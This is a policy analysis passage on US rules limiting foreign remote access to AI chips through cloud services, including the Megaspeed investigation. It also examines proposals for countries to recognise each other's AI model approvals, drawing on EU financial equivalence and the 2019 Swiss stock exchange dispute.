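Congress has been working on a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Senate version is S. 3519 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

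The bill could close the gap for chips that stay in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to apply export controls to some foreign access to computing power hosted there, and that cloud companies will likely need stricter customer checks as a result.

### The government's reasons and the early criticism

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by using them remotely. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence". The rule lists the uses the government fears, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

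A ban on sales alone leaves a large gap, because a laboratory training a model gets most of the same benefit from renting a chip as from owning it. But a rented chip stays in someone else's building, and the operator can end the contract. If the rule pushes Chinese companies from openly renting chips to smuggling them, the United States will have less control than before.

The immediate background to the rule was an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025,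 and American agents carried out on-site checks with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case, which was still open in November 2026.

Megaspeed was a large, known company, and Singapore cooperated, yet the case had run for about two years. This suggests that a rule that could require checks on data centres worldwide will be hard to enforce. There was also friction inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and the BIS announcement attributes the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS will still have to review the licences.

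Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from a small news site, raises the related objection that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. It adds that BIS didn't establish how much diversion new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of the old rules. The article also questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule and what compliance will cost. Companies already have to follow the 132-page rule, which BIS issued without first asking for comments, and they have until 19 January 2027 to object.

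The rule is likely to burden smaller operators outside the US more than others. A large operator can spread the work of tracing owners over thousands of customers, and American operators do not need the extra licence for the five countries. A smaller Malaysian or Brazilian operator has to do the same checks with fewer staff and may find it easier to refuse any customer with a Chinese shareholder, including customers the rule would allow.

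Four days before BIS filed the rule for publication, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure capacity abroad because they feared the bill in Congress. Operators now have until 17 February to end those contracts or get a licence for them if they exceed the threshold. The number of operators that apply will be an early indication of whether the rule is working, although a low number could mean either that they have dropped their Chinese customers or that they are not disclosing them.

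## Proposals for recognising another country's AI oversight

Recognition would let one country's approval of an AI model count in another, as equivalence does in finance, so developers wouldn't have to repeat similar tests in each. Most countries don't yet approve AI models before release, so recognition is still mainly a subject for researchers and diplomats.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

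Trager, Harack and colleagues made the first detailed proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A month earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had suggested that an international body could monitor whether countries adopt good AI rules, and that countries with poor rules might lose access to powerful AI.

Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each country's own regulator would oversee companies and models. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet international standards and a regulator that can enforce them. The standards might require a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Under such a rule, DeepSeek would have needed a licence to train R1, which falls below the EU's threshold for systemic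 risk.

Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, including goods made with the help of uncertified AI. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. A country that lost its certificate would therefore lose much of its foreign market for AI.

One version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified ally could lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the restrictions by default, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could unravel if one large market left.

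The scheme borrows from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well countries oversee air safety. The United States also assesses other countries' oversight itself, and a country importing AI could do the same.

### Relying on foreign regulators or private auditors

In 2024, the UK government was preparing a bill on the most advanced AI. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), written after a meeting of experts, recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

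If a Canadian regulator tested a Canadian company's model and assured Britain that it was safe, the company could sell it in Britain without repeating the tests. British officials could still act without waiting for Canada if they later found that criminals were using the model to attack hospitals. An EU regulator has less freedom to act against a broker authorised in another member state.

The paper's main recommendations don't cover what would happen if Canada withdrew its assurance. Britain could remove the model immediately, or let it stay while British officials ran their own tests.

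Countries don't need to recognise each other's decisions on everything. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) compares nine policy areas using four factors: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to countries with looser rules, differences in regulators' capacity, and the need for rules to work together. It finds strong benefits from international rules in areas including the oversight of companies that provide computing power.

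Tests for dangerous capabilities seem to score highly on all four factors. A model approved in Canada could harm people in Britain, for instance, and few countries have enough specialists to test models themselves. Rules on what a chatbot may say about local politics score much lower, so countries have less reason to accept each other's approvals under those rules.

Private auditors could do some of the oversight. Accreditation bodies, which check the auditors, already accept each other's work through international networks, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending these networks to AI. A company would get one certificate for how it manages AI and another for the product. The management certificate would provide little information about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a host country worried about that would need to look closely at the product assessment.

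### Guaranteed access for allies and importers

Recognition wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available abroad in June 2026, because the order against it came from the exporting country. Proposals for guaranteed access are meant to limit an exporter's freedom to cut off its customers.

Four days after the order, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. A diplomatic source said these partners could be countries or companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

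The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but the G7 has no formal powers. The exemption that the US government granted later that month covered US institutions, not allied countries. The US government would choose who was on a trusted-partner list, as it did for the country tiers of the repealed AI Diffusion Rule.

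Leicht's *Import Imperatives* instead proposes a contract called "compute for access". An importing government would support data centre construction and sign a framework agreement with large AI developers. In return, the developers would supply the government directly and guarantee terms for the country's businesses.

Leicht wants these agreements to deal with the risks of higher prices, reduced supply and a complete cutoff. A country that can switch between developers is less exposed to price rises, and one that uses data centres in several places is less exposed to shortages. Leicht accepts that no importer can fully avoid the risk of a cutoff. A country could still keep secure data centres for its most sensitive work and a somewhat weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

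A contract with a developer also can't override an export control such as the June order. A US government commitment to give notice before a cutoff would protect importers better, although no government is likely to promise this for a real emergency.

| Proposal | Who decides | What is recognised | What a host can still refuse | If approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation | A country's rules and enforcement | AI that fails the host's own stricter rules | The country loses access to members' AI markets |
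| Assurances under a UK law | A foreign regulator that Britain finds credible | The regulator's assurance about a company's systems | Systems that threaten harm in an emergency | Left open |
| Accredited certificates | Private auditors | The developer's management and its product | Depends on the host's law | Depends on the host's law |
| Trusted partners | The US government | The partner, which may be a country or a company | Any model | The partner loses its exemption |
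| Compute for access | The importing government and the developer | Nothing, because the contract only secures supply | Any model | The importer turns to other suppliers |

The last two proposals leave a host's own approval process unchanged. A country could have guaranteed access to a model and still ban it.

### How the EU grants and withdraws equivalence

Financial equivalence is the closest working example of recognition. According to the European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), the EU had made more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries by July 2019. Each decision covers one area of finance, such as credit ratings or clearing houses, so a country can qualify in one area but not another.

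The Commission requires a country's rules to fully achieve the same results as the EU's, and asks for stronger assurances from countries whose firms are likely to do a lot of business in the EU. It can also recognise only some firms or products, attach conditions or set an expiry date. After granting equivalence, it keeps checking how the foreign system works in practice. For example, the EU's insurance authority carried out an on-site assessment in Bermuda.

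**A country that meets every criterion still has no right to an equivalence decision.** The European Commission also considers sanctions, tax policy and other foreign policy priorities. It can withdraw equivalence unilaterally, although it normally talks to the country first and may allow a transition period.

A country can lose equivalence without lowering its standards. The EU tightened its rules on credit rating agencies in 2013. In July 2019, the European Commission renewed equivalence for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States, but repealed it for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. Some of the countries that lost it had decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing their laws.

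The same could easily happen with AI. If the EU recognised Canada's tests for hacking capabilities and then made its own tests stricter, Canada would have to match them or lose recognition. A country with one small developer might not bother, and that developer would then lose its European customers.

### The Swiss stock exchanges in 2019

In December 2018, the Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent until 30 June 2019, then let the decision expire. According to Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019), this was because of a lack of progress on a framework agreement, a wider treaty between Switzerland and the EU. The disputed issues, which included protection for Swiss workers and EU citizens' right to free movement (FOW, 2019), had little to do with how well Switzerland supervised its exchanges.

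Under EU law, investment firms could generally trade Swiss shares on Swiss exchanges only if the EU recognised those exchanges. This rule threatened SIX, the main Swiss exchange, which handled about 70% of trading in large Swiss companies' shares. Without recognition, much of EU firms' trading could have moved to exchanges inside the EU.

From 1 July, Switzerland applied a countermeasure it had prepared, prohibiting EU exchanges from offering trading in certain Swiss shares (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). Mondaq's *Lift of Swiss Protective Measures Against EU Trading Venues* explains that this worked because the EU's restriction didn't apply to shares that no longer traded in the EU, so EU firms could keep trading them in Switzerland.

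The EU didn't renew its recognition. Switzerland moved the measure into ordinary law in January 2024, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025). SIX's *Stock Market Equivalence EU / UK* explains that the EU later changed its rule, so Switzerland no longer needed to apply the measure to the EU.

Switzerland could limit the damage because European investors wanted Swiss shares and Switzerland could restrict where those shares were traded. The United States would have similar leverage in a dispute over recognising AI models, because European companies want American models. A small country whose models were easy to replace would have very little leverage.

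A hospital that has built a foreign AI model into its records system would need warning before recognition is withdrawn, at least as much as investors had when recognition in finance came with an expiry date. Recognition agreements for AI could require a notice period and list the permitted reasons for withdrawal. This would make it harder to use recognition as leverage in an unrelated dispute, but the host country would give up some of the discretion that the EU has kept in finance.

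### What trade law says about recognition

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization treaty, lets a country recognise another's licences or certificates by agreement or on its own. According to LegalBlog.ie's *GATS & Financial Services*, Article VII prohibits a country from using recognition to discriminate between other countries or to disguise a restriction on trade. It also requires a country with a recognition agreement to give others an adequate opportunity to negotiate access to that agreement or a comparable one.

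The WTO annex on financial services applies a similar principle to rules meant to keep financial firms sound. A country that recognises another's rules on its own initiative must let any other member show that it qualifies too.

If similar principles applied to AI, Britain could accept Canada's model tests and reject Brazil's, but it would have to give Brazil a chance to show that its tests were as good. A list of trusted allies would be harder to justify, because a country can be an ally without having good tests. Britain could instead rely on the treaty's security exception, which covers action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

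Trager and colleagues think their proposed ban on AI from uncertified countries would probably be lawful, although they note that whether trade law covers AI at all is debatable. If the security exception did not apply, a ban might have to pass a "necessity test". The result would depend on how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much the ban restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

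Whether there are alternatives to a ban that restrict trade less could be a harder question than the proposals suggest. A developer from an uncertified country could offer its model to the importing country for testing, which would restrict trade less than a ban. The importing country might reply that it doesn't have enough qualified staff to run the tests, which would be true of many countries.

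Finance provides little guidance on how such a dispute would end. Foster's *The Magnificent Seven* found many Article VII notifications in the WTO's databases, but few for financial services.

### Would developers choose the weakest regulator?

If all countries accepted each other's approvals, developers could seek out the most lenient regulator, much as online brokers could by basing themselves in Cyprus. Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* that research on AI rules has paid too little attention to this kind of strategic behaviour by countries and companies.

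Jurisdictional certification partly addresses this objection, because the international organisation would check both a country's rules and its ability to enforce them. A small country could also ask the organisation to monitor its developers, while keeping the power to punish them.

Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that outside assessment can change national rules, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

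The developers of the largest models are also less mobile than online brokers, because they need thousands of specialists and huge data centres. A more realistic danger is that a powerful country is too lenient with its own developers. An international organisation would find it much harder to withdraw a certificate from the United States than from Cyprus, because its members would lose access to many of the best models.

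### Dependence on the exporting country

Recognition could make an importing country more dependent on the exporter. If Britain accepted American tests and stopped doing its own, it might not notice if the American tests got worse. Caputo and colleagues want Britain's AI institute to keep advancing the science of testing, which would help it judge foreign assurances.

Expertise in testing AI models doesn't guarantee a country access to them, though. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* uses the June order as an example of how countries that rely on foreign models can lose access.

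Some researchers want middle-sized economies to build their own models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that existing, planned and achievable data centres could probably provide enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Uppsala University (2026) describes a memo that suggests starting with a small group of countries that share costs, access and key decisions.

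Leicht has argued both for and against such countries trying to develop their own frontier models. *Import Imperatives* calls them "exceedingly unlikely" to succeed, while *The Moonshot* argues for trying because American policy has become so volatile. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies.

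Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that organising an alternative to American and Chinese technology would be difficult, partly because the United States could offer individual countries separate deals. An easier option is to prepare to switch suppliers, which ORF Middle East recommends planning for from the start. It considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business tasks. If so, dependence is most serious for the few uses that need the best models, such as defending against advanced cyberattacks.

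### No agreed test for dangerous capabilities

Two careful regulators may still be testing for different things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content the model produces. A model could therefore need approval in South Korea but fall outside the rules of a country that had agreed to recognise Korean approvals, or the reverse.

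Governments that share a test may still reach different conclusions. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how dangerous a jailbreak was, although both knew what it could do. Two governments could disagree just as easily, because they face different enemies and have different hospitals to protect.

Secrecy makes agreement harder. Trager and colleagues expect that countries can share some tests, such as whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. Other tests depend on technical knowledge that a leading country wouldn't want its rivals to have, so a host might have to accept another country's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Trager and colleagues suggest limiting access to a few staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with sensitive intelligence, but they don't expect this to solve the whole problem.

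Countries could start by recognising each other's test results and leave the final decision to each host country. The Canadian regulator would report what it tested and how the model performed, and Britain would decide whether the risk was acceptable. The developer would avoid repeating the most expensive tests, and the two governments wouldn't have to agree on how much risk to allow.

### Models that change faster than approvals

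Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If a host country took six months to recognise each approval, it would still be considering the first model when the developer replaced it. The EU's credit rating repeals came six years after the legal change that led to them.

Recognising a country's regime avoids this delay, because any model its regulator approves can enter the host's market immediately, including any approved by mistake. A host could accept the foreign regime's approvals for ordinary models but require a separate decision for those with dangerous capabilities.

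An approval would also have to specify the safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so a host that recognised an approval of "the model" might admit both, even if the home regulator had tested only Fable. A developer that weakened a filter after approval could cause the same problem without releasing a new model.

Withdrawing an approval would do little once people have copies of an open model, so a host country worried about a dangerous one would need to raise its concerns while the home regulator was still deciding whether to approve it. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering developers of open models free evaluations and safety certification to give them a reason to take part.
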